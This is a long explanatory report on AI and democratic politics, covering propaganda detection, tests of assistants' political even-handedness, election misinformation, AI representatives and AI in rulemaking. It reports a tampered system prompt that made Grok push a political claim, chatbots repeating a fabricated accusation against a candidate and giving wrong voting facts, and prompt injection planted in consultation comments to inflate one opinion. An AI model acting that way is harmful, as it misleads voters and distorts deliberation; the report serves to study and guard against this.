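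A flag alone is a poor reason to remove an account, so the platform could first ask the account holder for an anonymous proof of personhood or have an employee review the account. If a second test had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, 9,025 agents and 396 people would fail both. In practice, the mistakes would overlap. For example, someone who schedules her posts and writes in a second language with an AI's help might fail both tests. She needs to know that the platform has flagged her and to have a person hear her appeal.

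Schroeder and colleagues also suggest optional "AI shields", which would label suspicious posts and let users hide them or move them down their feeds. The posts would stay available to everyone else, but a swarm could abuse the system by reporting its opponents. Outside auditors should check the detectors too, because fake accounts inflate the activity figures that bring platforms revenue.

### Why origin is easier to agree on than truth

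Two parties that disagree about whether a tram would hurt local shops can still agree on how to find out whether one operator runs forty accounts claiming it would. Login records, payments and contracts are all relevant, and their interpretation doesn't depend on the investigator's opinion of trams. If an official had to rule on whether the posts were true, whoever appointed that official would gain some control over the debate. For this reason, Schroeder and colleagues prefer to judge origin and coordination, although they note that professional fact-checkers have been remarkably accurate.

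Rules on origin still leave room for bias, because someone has to define coordination. In 2018, Meta's definition of "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" covered groups that worked together to mislead others about who they were or what they were doing. According to research cited by Kunst and colleagues, the company later narrowed its focus to "adversarial threat actors", which leaves out much coordinated activity by people who identify themselves. A government could narrow a legal definition in the same way to spare its own supporters. The definition should therefore depend on what the organisers do, whoever they are. Even a neutral definition would not cover a minister who lies under her own name, so rules on origin cannot replace rules on accuracy.

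### Real accounts with a hidden organiser

In cyborg propaganda, real supporters post messages that an AI wrote under central direction. Rules that only distinguish humans from bots do not catch it. Each supporter could hold a valid personhood credential, and a detector that looks for repeated phrases would miss the messages because their wording varies. An "AI-generated" label would be accurate but would not reveal that thousands of other people had received the same instruction.

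Kunst and colleagues propose classifying the organisations that run the coordination software as political action committees, the American groups that must report the money they raise and spend on elections. This would put the duty of disclosure on the organisations without restricting what any individual citizen may say.

A principle could read: "Anyone who supplies political messages for other people to post as their own must make the common source visible on each post." A campaign that sends each of 5,000 supporters a different caption would have to name itself on all 5,000 posts. The rule would not cover a union that asks its members to write to their councillors in their own words, or a resident whose assistant polishes her letter about a bus route. It would cover a union that supplied finished letters, as many have done for decades. The union could comply by printing one line with its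 name on each letter, and members could still send as many letters as they liked.

The principle does not settle what to do when fifty residents separately ask the same assistant for help and send the council similar letters of objection. Nobody organised them, so there is no sponsor to name, but a coordination detector might wrongly flag them all. The council should count all fifty residents as objecting, but if the assistant suggested the same argument to each of them, the council should not treat the repetition as fifty independent judgments that the argument is right.

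## Keeping AI assistants honest and even-handed on politics

When fifty residents ask the same assistant for help with their objections, whoever controls the assistant can influence all fifty letters. An episode in May 2025 showed how easily this can happen. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions that people post on X, Musk's social network. Early on 14 May, someone changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before every conversation. Grok then began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about other subjects. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that a user who asked about the salary of the baseball player Max Scherzer got an answer about murdered farmers and an anti-apartheid song.

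In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that the change bypassed the company's review process. xAI reversed it and began publishing Grok's system prompts but didn't say who was responsible, according to Cheddar. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had given the same explanation for an incident in February.

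Users caught the May 2025 change within hours because it was so clumsy. An instruction to put one party's arguments first whenever someone asked about taxes would have been much harder to notice. Its effect on each user might be small, as in the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, but a company's assistant may answer millions of people on every topic. If companies publish their prompts, outsiders can catch changes like this one, but they can't see a slant that comes from training. A principle therefore also has to set a standard for the answers themselves, which anyone can test.

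### Four ways to write the principle

Suppose a voter asks an assistant whether her state should raise its minimum wage. The company that provides the assistant could make it refuse all political questions, but that would leave her with whatever else she can find, and someone would have to decide which questions are political. Users may disagree about whether a question about vaccines or flood insurance is political or practical.

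The assistant could instead present several sides. This suits questions where people disagree about values or the evidence is mixed. It works badly where the evidence is clear, because giving two sides equal space implies that the evidence supports them equally. Someone also has to choose which sides to include, and a summary of the two largest parties' views on the minimum wage would leave out a small party that wants to abolish it.

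A third option is to help every side equally when asked. If one user wants a speech for a higher minimum wage and another wants a speech against it, both should get good speeches. The assistant then writes a lot of one-sided text, but its users choose the side. But equal help does not produce equal influence if one side's supporters use the assistant much more.

Finally, the assistant could state a view openly. A voter who knows that an assistant favours a higher minimum wage can take that into account, as she would with a newspaper's editorial. But an assistant with hundreds of millions of users would give one company's opinion a wider reach than any newspaper has.

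These options can be combined. A sensible rule for assistants offered to the general public is to present several sides by default, help each side equally on request, and offer no political opinion unless the user asks for one. But a political party's own chatbot can argue for the party as long as it makes clear who runs it and keeps to the facts.

### Whether neutrality is possible

Critics argue that no answer about politics can be neutral, because the assistant has to choose which facts to include, which to put first, and whether to write "estate tax" or "death tax". Aiming for the political centre doesn't solve the problem, because the centre is also a position, and it differs between countries and decades. The centre can also be wrong, as a middle view on votes for women would have been in 1900.

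The argument is correct, but measurement is still useful, because a tester can check whether an assistant treats opposed positions alike without knowing which is right. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who says "I hate cats" but isn't biased against them, because he dislikes all animals equally. Similarly, an assistant that demands strong evidence for conservative proposals is biased only if it doesn't demand the same for other proposals.

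Consistency still depends on judgments about which positions are counterparts. Phan and colleagues pair socialism with capitalism, Obama with Reagan, and Islam with Christianity. A Muslim conservative might object to his religion counting as the left-wing half of a pair. Equal treatment is also wrong for some pairs. An assistant should not help someone argue for a false election date as readily as for the correct one.

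### Scoring a pair of answers

To measure even-handedness, a tester makes the same request for two opposed positions and compares the answers. For example, one user might ask for a 300-word article arguing that voters should have to show photo identification, and another might ask for one of the same length arguing that they should not.

| | Article for photo ID | Article against photo ID |
|---|---|---|
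| Help | 300 words, four reasons, examples for each | 190 words, two reasons, no examples |
| Accuracy | 9 of 10 checkable claims correct | 5 of 5 correct |
| Tone | Begins with the argument | Begins by warning that the subject is divisive |

Comparing the two articles shows that the assistant was careful with only one side, which someone who read only the second article might miss. The more helpful article is also the one with the error, so adding the scores into a single total would hide a conflict between helpfulness and accuracy that the tester needs to know about.

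One pair proves little, because a model's answers vary from run to run, so the tester repeats the exercise on many topics and records which side did better on each. The assistant is biased if the gaps mostly favour one side, and erratic if they favour each side about equally often.

### The companies' own tests

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of this kind with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests included essays, funny stories and evaluations of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, deciding for each pair whether one was better or the two were similarly helpful. A model's even-handedness score is the share of pairs that the grader judged similarly helpful. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anthropic considers the differences between the top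 four too small to matter.

The score does not show which side got the better answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, falling short on about 81 of 1,350 pairs, and would have scored the same whether conservatives got the worse answer in all 81 or in half of them. The score also only partly reflects accuracy. According to Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the grader considers accuracy when it compares explanations and advice, but compares persuasive essays on evidence and persuasiveness, so two equally misleading essays could pass.

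One of Anthropic's models graded the others and itself, which is an obvious weakness. Anthropic checked a sample with GPT-5 as the grader, and the two agreed on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. But most pairs were even-handed, so the graders would often have agreed by chance. On a measure that corrects for this, where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.55. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* attributes part of the disagreement to GPT-5 sometimes rating a pair even-handed when one user got a real answer and the other got only a remark that the issue was complex.

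The comparison between companies was also imperfect. Anthropic ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without one, even though it had found that these prompts can noticeably affect results. The test covers only American politics. It also covers only a single reply to each request, so it would miss an assistant that became more partisan over a long conversation.

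OpenAI measures something different. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions, with five versions for each of 100 topics. On the Mexican border, they range from a question about "racist border militarization" to one from a user who believes the country is being invaded. A good answer may match the user's tone, but its facts and coverage should stay the same. A grading model looks for five faults:

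- dismissing the user's view;
- amplifying it with charged language;
- presenting political opinions as the assistant's own;
- covering one side when the user did not ask for that;
- refusing to answer without a good reason.

OpenAI found that GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of its earlier models. Neutral questions produced little bias and emotionally charged ones produced more, especially strongly worded liberal ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers showed any sign of political bias. Most ChatGPT answers aren't about politics, so the rate among political answers would be higher. If one answer in 200 concerned politics, 0.01% of all answers would be 2% of the political ones. The test leaves out answers that rely on web search, which many election questions need.

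GPT-5 was the least biased of the models in OpenAI's test and came fifth of six in Anthropic's. These results are compatible because OpenAI compared GPT-5 only with its own older models, and the tests measure different things. OpenAI's test measures whether an assistant stays balanced when a user is angry, while Anthropic's mostly measures whether it helps users with opposing views equally. An assistant can do well on one and badly on the other, so a principle that requires "even-handedness" should specify which of these it means, or require both.

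### Training a model to be consistent

Phan and colleagues, mostly from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, set a stricter test. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, to criticise Christianity and then Islam. It listed many harms of Christianity, but declined to make a "blanket attack" on Islam and offered a milder critique of particular laws and movements. Someone who saw only one of these answers might find it reasonable.

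The researchers wrote requests about 50 pairs of topics and scored the answers in two ways. Sentiment consistency measures whether the wording and framing are alike across a pair, using a list of 38 techniques such as choosing only favourable facts. Helpfulness consistency measures how directly and fully the model answers. Both scores are needed because a model could easily do well on the first by giving vague, cautious answers that are useless to everyone, or on the second by enthusiastically adopting each user's slant.

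They then trained Qwen3-14B, a small, freely available model from Alibaba, on roughly 1,000 requests. For about half of them, another model had written a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer in advance, and Qwen earned the most reward for a reply that fell midway between the two. The researchers multiplied this reward by a score for helpfulness, so a perfectly balanced reply that said nothing useful earned little. On the other half, Qwen earned reward for direct, substantial answers.

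| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |

After training, the small model beat every commercial model the researchers tested. Its score on Anthropic's set of paired requests, which it had not trained on, also rose from 82% to 98%. A company that wanted a more consistent assistant could therefore probably get one cheaply. Changing the instructions did less. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude models Anthropic's published prompt on even-handedness, the models' wording became more consistent, but their answers became less helpful by about the same amount.

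One weakness of the method is how it defines balance. If the left-leaning sample answer is moderate and the right-leaning one is extreme, the midpoint will lean right. Even with well-chosen samples, the truth about a factual question may not lie halfway between them. Training also moved the model's own policy preferences toward the centre, which some people would count as a bias. The researchers acknowledge that the topics are mostly American and that they tested only single replies.

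The study also measured text, not its effect on readers. Hewitt and colleagues tested six models and found they had similar effects on opinion, so differences in even-handedness scores may matter less for public opinion than they appear to. These differences still matter to a user who gets a worse answer because of her politics.

Scores can also change quickly between versions. Grok 4 scored 96% in Anthropic's test, but Grok 4.3 scored 53% when Phan and colleagues used the same kind of paired requests. Different settings may explain some of the difference. A drafter should require a new test for each release, and should require that the requests, the grader's instructions and the direction of any gaps be published.

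### Company rules and the American order

OpenAI publishes its rules for its models in a document called the Model Spec. In an early 2025 version, OpenAI told models to avoid "steering users with an agenda". Developers building on the models could override the neutral default, but deliberate deception broke OpenAI's usage policies, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails*. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, faithfulness is the foundation, and the new version relies more on the model's judgment where instructions don't cover a situation. Broad values can apply to situations nobody foresaw, but it is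 harder for outsiders to check whether a model follows them than whether it follows a rule such as "do not volunteer political opinions".

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which describes how Claude should think and behave, is more specific about politics. By default, Claude should give balanced information, use neutral terms, make the best case for most viewpoints on request, and generally not volunteer its political opinions. It should also stay accurate on sensitive subjects. Businesses that build on Claude can change these defaults within limits. Anthropic's 2025 article on political bias likewise exempts customers who use Claude through its developer interface, if they follow its usage policy. A voter who uses Claude through another company's app therefore can't be sure that it will be even-handed, and may not know that she is talking to Claude.

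Anthropic has also published some of the character traits it trains into Claude, including a refusal to write rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views". Yet in its even-handedness test, the company prompts models for persuasive political essays and counts a refusal against them. The trait and the test are consistent only if a single essay for a user doesn't count as undue influence, and the wording doesn't specify where undue influence begins.

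President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful, including about what is uncertain, and that are "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Suppliers can show compliance by disclosing documents such as system prompts and test results. A supplier that loses a contract for breaking these rules may have to pay for removing the model.

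The order and the company texts all call for accuracy and allow one-sided answers when a user requests them. They differ mainly in who can enforce them. A company can rewrite its own rules at any time, and its users can only complain or leave, while the government can enforce the order by ending a contract. The order also singles out one set of ideas by telling developers not to favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

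### When a government defines neutrality

Governments have a reasonable interest in how the software they buy behaves. A benefits office should not use an assistant that writes better letters for supporters of one party. Elected officials have a stronger claim to set that standard than a company's executives. The order also covers only federal purchases, so a company could in principle sell a different model to everyone else.

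Companies prefer to maintain one version of a model, so a condition on government contracts can affect what the public gets. Vague conditions make this worse, because a supplier that cannot tell what an official will object to has a reason to avoid anything the current administration might dislike. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reported that three months after the order, it was still unclear how companies could comply. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic published its even-handedness results while the administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI". But Anthropic had reported on political bias in its models since February 2025, before the order, so the timing doesn't prove that the pressure caused the work.

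China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", which makes agreement with the state part of what counts as an acceptable answer. The American order is far milder, but a drafter can test it by imagining that a later president replaced "DEI" with "climate denial" or "Christian nationalism" and kept every other word. Supporters of the present order would probably object. They would have less reason to object to an order that named no ideology and required suppliers to publish their results on paired requests.

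A government that wants even-handed assistants should therefore specify how to test them and let others judge the results. It could require paired tests, have people from opposing parties choose the topics, and let any researcher repeat the tests. Officials would still influence the outcome by choosing the testers, but they would find it harder to punish a particular answer. OpenAI makes a similar point about its own power, writing that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

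### Accuracy about elections

An assistant can be even-handed and still be wrong. If it gives Democrats and Republicans the same incorrect registration deadline, people in both parties may lose their chance to vote. Facts about voting need a separate standard for accuracy, and they are easier to check than political balance because election offices publish the right answers.

Before the November 2026 midterms, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features. The questions came from common Google searches and covered 63 close races. The nonprofit's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) reports that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics in an October sample stated a wrong or outdated fact. Some of those errors were harmless, but 5.9% of answers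 could have made a voter miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

Accuracy varied more by assistant than by question. About a third of Claude's answers on voting were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. In April, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) had set a goal of answering such questions accurately and impartially. According to McQue's report on the chatbots, Anthropic responded that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got similar results on Claude's ordinary website.

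When researchers asked the same voting questions in English and Spanish, 32% of the Spanish questions produced a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the English ones. A test that pairs liberal and conservative requests would not detect this gap, so testers should also compare languages.

In September, *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported another study, which rated nearly a third of voting answers incomplete or outdated. The October figure does not count answers that were merely incomplete, so it does not necessarily show that accuracy had improved. The Washington Post asked six chatbots for voter guides for addresses in every American county and analysed more than 3,000 of the guides. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a ChatGPT guide that included a Missouri Senate race that did not exist.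 Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. Many errors came from websites that also seemed to contain AI-generated mistakes. The errors occurred even though OpenAI and Anthropic had both arranged supplies of trusted election information.

A principle for answering questions about voting rules can be strict. An assistant should give the official source and its date, and if it can't confirm a rule, it should direct the voter to her election office. Refusing to answer is safer than giving a wrong deadline, but it helps the voter less than giving her the office's phone number.

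News about candidates is harder, because there may be no official source. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. It was probably AI-generated, and researchers linked it to Storm-1516, a Russian group known for fake whistleblower videos. More than 850,000 people viewed it in a day before X suspended the account that posted it.

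By the next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the claim to people who asked whether Talarico had been accused of sexual abuse. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* adds that AI Overview cited pages that did not mention the matter. Both companies had announced election safeguards in September. The group may not have been targeting chatbots, unlike propaganda networks that seem designed to get into chatbots' training data. The group benefited from a data void because the claim was so new. Nobody has reported how many voters saw the chatbots' answers.

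An honest answer would have said that the only source for the accusation was an anonymous video and that no reliable outlet had confirmed it. The Council on Foreign Relations article recommends this kind of warning when information is scarce, and many search engines already give one. Presenting both sides, the accusation and Talarico's denial, would have treated an invented event as a real dispute. A bare "yes" would also have been misleading, even though someone had technically accused him.

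Even-handedness does apply to how assistants handle such accusations in general. A company could test whether its assistant is equally sceptical of an unconfirmed video about a Republican and one about a Democrat. Innovating for the Public Good included questions based on political attacks, but only attacks against Democratic candidates, so its results can't show whether the assistants treat the two parties alike.

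## Deciding which political functions must stay with people

A voter whose assistant answers political questions accurately might want it to do more, such as speak for her at a residents' meeting or choose how she votes. A government might want an agent to write its regulations. Accuracy alone would not settle whether to hand over these jobs, because some political activities may lose part of their value when software does them.

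### The case for limits on delegation

The political scientist Mark Warren describes three problems that democratic institutions must solve: including everyone who is entitled to take part, forming a common agenda, and making decisions together. AI agents could help with each, but there are reasons to keep people doing the central work.

Suppose a council has never heard from the Somali-speaking tenants on an estate, so it commissions AI agents to represent them at a planning meeting. The agents might describe the tenants' interests correctly, but the tenants still haven't taken part, and the other residents haven't listened to them. If inclusion is partly a relationship between people, the agents provide only a substitute for inclusion.

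Agreeing on an agenda can also change the people involved. A shopkeeper who wants more parking may hear from a mother whose son was hit by a car, and start asking what would suit the street instead of his shop. Software that calculated the best compromise between their original views would skip that change.

The case for keeping decisions with people is strongest for collective decisions, because somebody usually loses. A resident who loses a vote by 60 to 40 can see how it happened and demand a recount, which gives her a reason to accept the result. She would have no such reason if she lost a decision made by a neural network that weighed everyone's interests. Publishing its billions of parameters wouldn't help, since neither she nor her neighbours could understand them. On this view, democracy is a fair way to settle competing claims, which is a different task from calculating what the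 public wants.

One objection to keeping political functions from AI agents is that citizens already delegate many of them to other people. Members of parliament vote on their behalf, parties set the agenda and lawyers argue their cases. Voters cannot know what a politician is thinking either, and party leaders make deals in private.

The reply shows that delegation as such is compatible with democracy. But a member of parliament gets her authority from an election whose count others can check. She votes in public, journalists can question her, and voters can remove her. A lawyer follows her client's instructions and can lose her licence. An AI representative would need comparable checks, such as a public record of what it said and an easy way to dismiss it. The reply is weaker against the argument about taking part, because voters who let an agent choose their representative may no longer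 be making a political choice themselves.

The answer also depends on what would happen without the agent. A nurse who works nights and could never attend a consultation loses little if an agent speaks for her. But if the council then cancels its public meetings because agents can attend instead, everyone loses the chance to attend in person. A principle could therefore allow agents to add to human participation but forbid public bodies from using them as a reason to reduce it.

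### Experiments with AI representatives

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, tested how people feel about being represented by software. They asked 746 Americans to divide a budget among four priorities on topics in AI policy. On privacy, for example, the priorities included limiting government surveillance and requiring consent for the use of personal data. Each participant tried three processes in random order.

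| Process | What happened | Average satisfaction out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | The participant debated with four AI agents playing other citizens | 7.6 |
| AI representative | An agent interviewed the participant, then debated on their behalf | 6.9 |
| Single AI | One model interviewed the participant and wrote the budget alone | 6.1 |

The researchers report that the representative closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion. That figure matches the results of a questionnaire that participants completed after each process. When participants compared the three processes side by side, the gaps in standardised units were 0.33 and 0.57, so the representative closed

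0.33 ÷ 0.57 ≈ 58% of the gap.

On fairness, participants rated the representative and direct discussion about equally.

Participants generally thought that their agent represented them accurately, and differences in perceived accuracy explained almost none of their preference for speaking themselves. This fits the view that people value taking part as well as having their opinions passed on. One participant complained of having "no agency in the discussion". The evidence that discussion changes people more when they do it themselves is weaker. Participants moved 15.4 percentage points of their own budget after direct discussion and 13.9 after an agent spoke for them.

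In this experiment, "direct discussion" meant one person talking with machines, so the results are weak evidence about discussion with other citizens. Anthis and colleagues asked participants to compare an AI representative with a discussion among people, which the participants had not tried, and opinion was evenly split.

The researchers also ran 5,947 discussions among agents representing simulated people. An agent had more influence on the final budget if it spoke later or if its instructions were to write longer messages, cooperate less or state its preferences in numbers. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those on any of the four other models, and agents on Mistral Large had less. Two citizens who care equally about an issue could therefore have unequal influence because one writes better instructions or has a better model. A public body could give everyone the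 same model, equal word limits and a random place in the speaking order, but nobody has tested whether this would be enough.

Agents may also agree too easily. In 1,000 earlier simulations, agents asked to write a policy on AI swarms ended every discussion at the earliest possible round. The researchers switched to a task about dividing a budget because they wanted disagreements that lasted. A tenant in a dispute with her landlord might not want a representative that settles so quickly.

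### Predicting what a citizen wants

An agent that votes on many proposals has to predict its user's views on questions she has never considered. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, tested such predictions with data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. On a website, 267 volunteers had repeatedly chosen between pairs of policies from a list of 67. Gudiño-Rosero trained six language models on data from half the volunteers, then used them to predict the other half's choices from characteristics such as age, education and political orientation.

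The best model was right about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the time, the models also did better than assuming that people on the left always prefer the left-wing candidate's proposals and people on the right the other candidate's. But errors add up quickly. If an agent with 77% accuracy voted on ten proposals and its errors were independent, the chance that it would match its user's view on all ten would be

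0.77¹⁰ ≈ 7%.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the agents had no information about the individual's past choices, so a current assistant that has that information could well do better. It would still matter whose views it got wrong. All six models predicted liberals more accurately than conservatives or centrists, and graduates more accurately than people without degrees, even after the researcher balanced the training data. If agents with these errors voted for everyone, the outcome could shift against the groups whose views they predict less accurately. Reversing the order of the two policies also changed more than 30% of the predictions in some cases.

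The models were more useful for estimating the views of the whole group. The choices of a random 5% of volunteers, about 13 people, accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in how popular the proposals were overall. Adding predicted choices for other volunteers raised this to about 75%. A council could use such estimates to decide which proposals to put to residents, who would then choose for themselves.

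Hostile text can misdirect an agent that reads other people's arguments, just as it can misdirect a resident's agent on a web page. In an online consultation, a participant might add a line telling the software to treat her opinion as the majority view. Gudiño-Rosero studied such attacks, called prompt injection, on models that write consensus statements, using data from a 2023 British deliberation. The attacks tried to amplify some opinions, suppress others or redirect the consensus. According to the thesis, reasoning made the models more resistant, but not necessarily immune. A human chair would ignore an instruction to record one person's opinion as everyone's.

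### Rules written with AI

American agencies are already using AI to write regulations. Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026) carries an abstract by the law professor Bridget Dooling, who accepts that AI can help legitimately but explains why its improper use is hard to challenge. Anyone who wants to sue has to know which rule AI helped to write, but agencies don't disclose this for particular rules, and AI-written text can go unnoticed. Courts also generally presume that officials have done their work properly unless a challenger shows otherwise (the "presumption of regularity").

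AI can also help repeal rules. In July 2025, The Washington Post reported that the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency had built an AI tool to identify regulations to remove, aiming to cut about half of them. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports growing concern that AI will make the administration's decisions harder to explain and defend. According to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), former federal officials have warned that courts may overturn actions taken with AI.

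American courts can strike down a rule, or the repeal of one, if the agency did not give a reasoned explanation. If software selects a safety rule for repeal and then writes the justification, the officials who signed it may be unable to say which evidence they considered, even if the document is fluent. The threat of a lawsuit gives agencies some reason to be careful, but only if challengers can find out how the agency used AI. Agencies should therefore record in each rule's public file which AI tools they used, for which parts, and who checked the output.

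AI's help might not make a rule better, even if the rule is lawful. Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, argues that if agencies' incentives stay the same, AI may produce better-looking justifications instead of better decisions. He is responding to Caputo, who proposed using AI to process public comments and is more optimistic about what AI could do for government. In a note on Broughel's article, Caputo calls this danger "scrutability theater" and agrees that agencies need incentives to use AI well.

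Broughel has the stronger point about written justifications. A 300-page analysis used to show that an agency had at least spent months on a question. If software can write one overnight to support any conclusion, its length and polish show very little. But AI could also improve a decision, for instance by finding a study that contradicts the agency's estimate. Checking results is the way to tell whether AI improved a decision or only helped justify it, and Broughel wants reforms that hold agencies accountable for outcomes. Before adopting a rule, an agency could be required to predict how many hospital admissions it would prevent, and an outside body could compare the prediction with the figures five years later.

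### Albania's AI minister

Albania's government has gone further, at least in appearance, by giving an AI system called Diella the rank of minister. Diella began as a chatbot that the country's National Agency for Information Society built with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026). Its official purpose is to fight corruption in public procurement, the government's purchasing of goods and services.

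There is no clear public evidence that Diella has decided who wins a contract. In *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, an Albanian government page from the Media and Information Agency, Prime Minister Edi Rama describes a new electronic procurement system that the government was only ready to start building, and he presents Diella as still in preparation for its role there. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports that Diella has introduced the reform in a video message.

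The timetable is also unclear. Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj* reports that economy minister Delina Ibrahimaj said the government aimed to bring AI into procurement by autumn of the following year. The headline of Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi”, Ibrahimaj* gives the start date only as "within autumn".

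The government page says that people will still make the decisions. Yet Rama expects Diella to oversee the technical specifications, the price ceilings and the evaluation of bids. An official who signs the award after software has handled all of these may have little left to decide. Calling Diella a minister adds to the confusion, because a parliament can question a human minister and voters can punish her party, but nobody can hold software responsible in the same way.

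After Diella's first year, prosecutors were investigating the agency that developed it over alleged bid-rigging, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). The allegation doesn't show that anyone tampered with Diella. But although software cannot take a bribe, whoever writes its instructions can still favour a friend's company, so a government that automates procurement needs auditors who do not answer to the agency that runs the system.

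### When every order is obeyed

Automation could also remove a check on political leaders. Suppose a president orders the tax authority to investigate everyone who donated to the opposition. Today, dozens of officials have to carry out the order, and any of them could refuse, delay or tell a journalist. If each of 50 officials independently had a 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is

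1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

If AI agents did the work and only two officials supervised them, the chance would fall to about 10%. Real officials do not decide independently, since they share loyalties and fear the same punishment, so the figures only illustrate how much protection comes from needing many people. AI agents usually carry out instructions, so a leader who controlled enough of them could direct the state almost without needing other people's cooperation.

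Obedience has advantages too. Officials sometimes obstruct lawful policies that voters chose, or do favours for relatives. A more reliable civil service would give elections more effect, and software could help detect officials who break the rules. Developers could also train agents to refuse unlawful orders. But the developers would then partly decide which government orders take effect, and agents might mistakenly refuse legitimate orders.

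A sensible compromise is to automate routine services but require several people to approve any use of the state's power against individuals, such as tax investigations, arrests or removals from the electoral register. Those people need legal protection if they refuse. The system should also send a record of every such order to a court or auditor that the leader cannot dismiss.

### Four questions for deciding what to delegate

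A drafter can test a proposed use of AI by asking:

1. Can someone reverse the decision before it does serious harm?
2. Can the people affected contest it before a person with the power to change it?
3. Can those who lose see the reasons, in terms they can follow?
4. Which named person makes the decision?

The answers depend on how an office sets up the task, as well as on the task itself.

| Task | Reversible? | Contestable? | Reasons visible? | Named decider |
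|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising comments | Yes, if the office keeps the originals | Yes, if senders can see the summary in time | Yes, if each point links to the comments behind it | Official who relies on the summary |
| Drafting a rule | Usually, until it takes effect | Yes, through comments and courts | Only if officials can explain the choices themselves | Head of the agency |
| Awarding a contract | Difficult once work starts | Yes, if losing bidders can appeal before signing | Yes, if the office publishes criteria and scores | Official who signs the award |
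| Casting a vote | No | No, because ballots are secret | Voters owe nobody their reasons | The voter |

An office can have an agent draft a summary of public comments if staff check a random sample of the comments for arguments the draft left out. A wrong summary does little lasting harm if someone notices the error before the decision. An agent can also draft a rule and check it for contradictions, but officials should choose the rule's aim and decide who bears its burdens. They should write down those choices before the agent drafts a justification, so that the agent's output doesn't determine the reasons.

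Contracts need more caution because money and jobs depend on each award. An agent could check that bids are complete and flag prices that look coordinated. A person should judge the bids against published criteria, and the office should wait before signing so that losing bidders can appeal.

A vote fails the tests of reversal and appeal because a voter cannot retrieve her ballot if an agent picks the wrong candidate. Some countries let a voter appoint another person to vote for her, but Britain limits how many voters one proxy can act for. One company's model could choose for millions, and a single error or hidden instruction could affect them all. The rule should therefore allow software to mark a ballot exactly as a blind voter directs, but require that the voter choose the candidate herself.

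### Telling real review from a signature

An official who approves 400 recommendations in four hours is named as the decision-maker, but she has only 36 seconds for each, which might be enough to check a date of birth but not to read a disputed disability claim.

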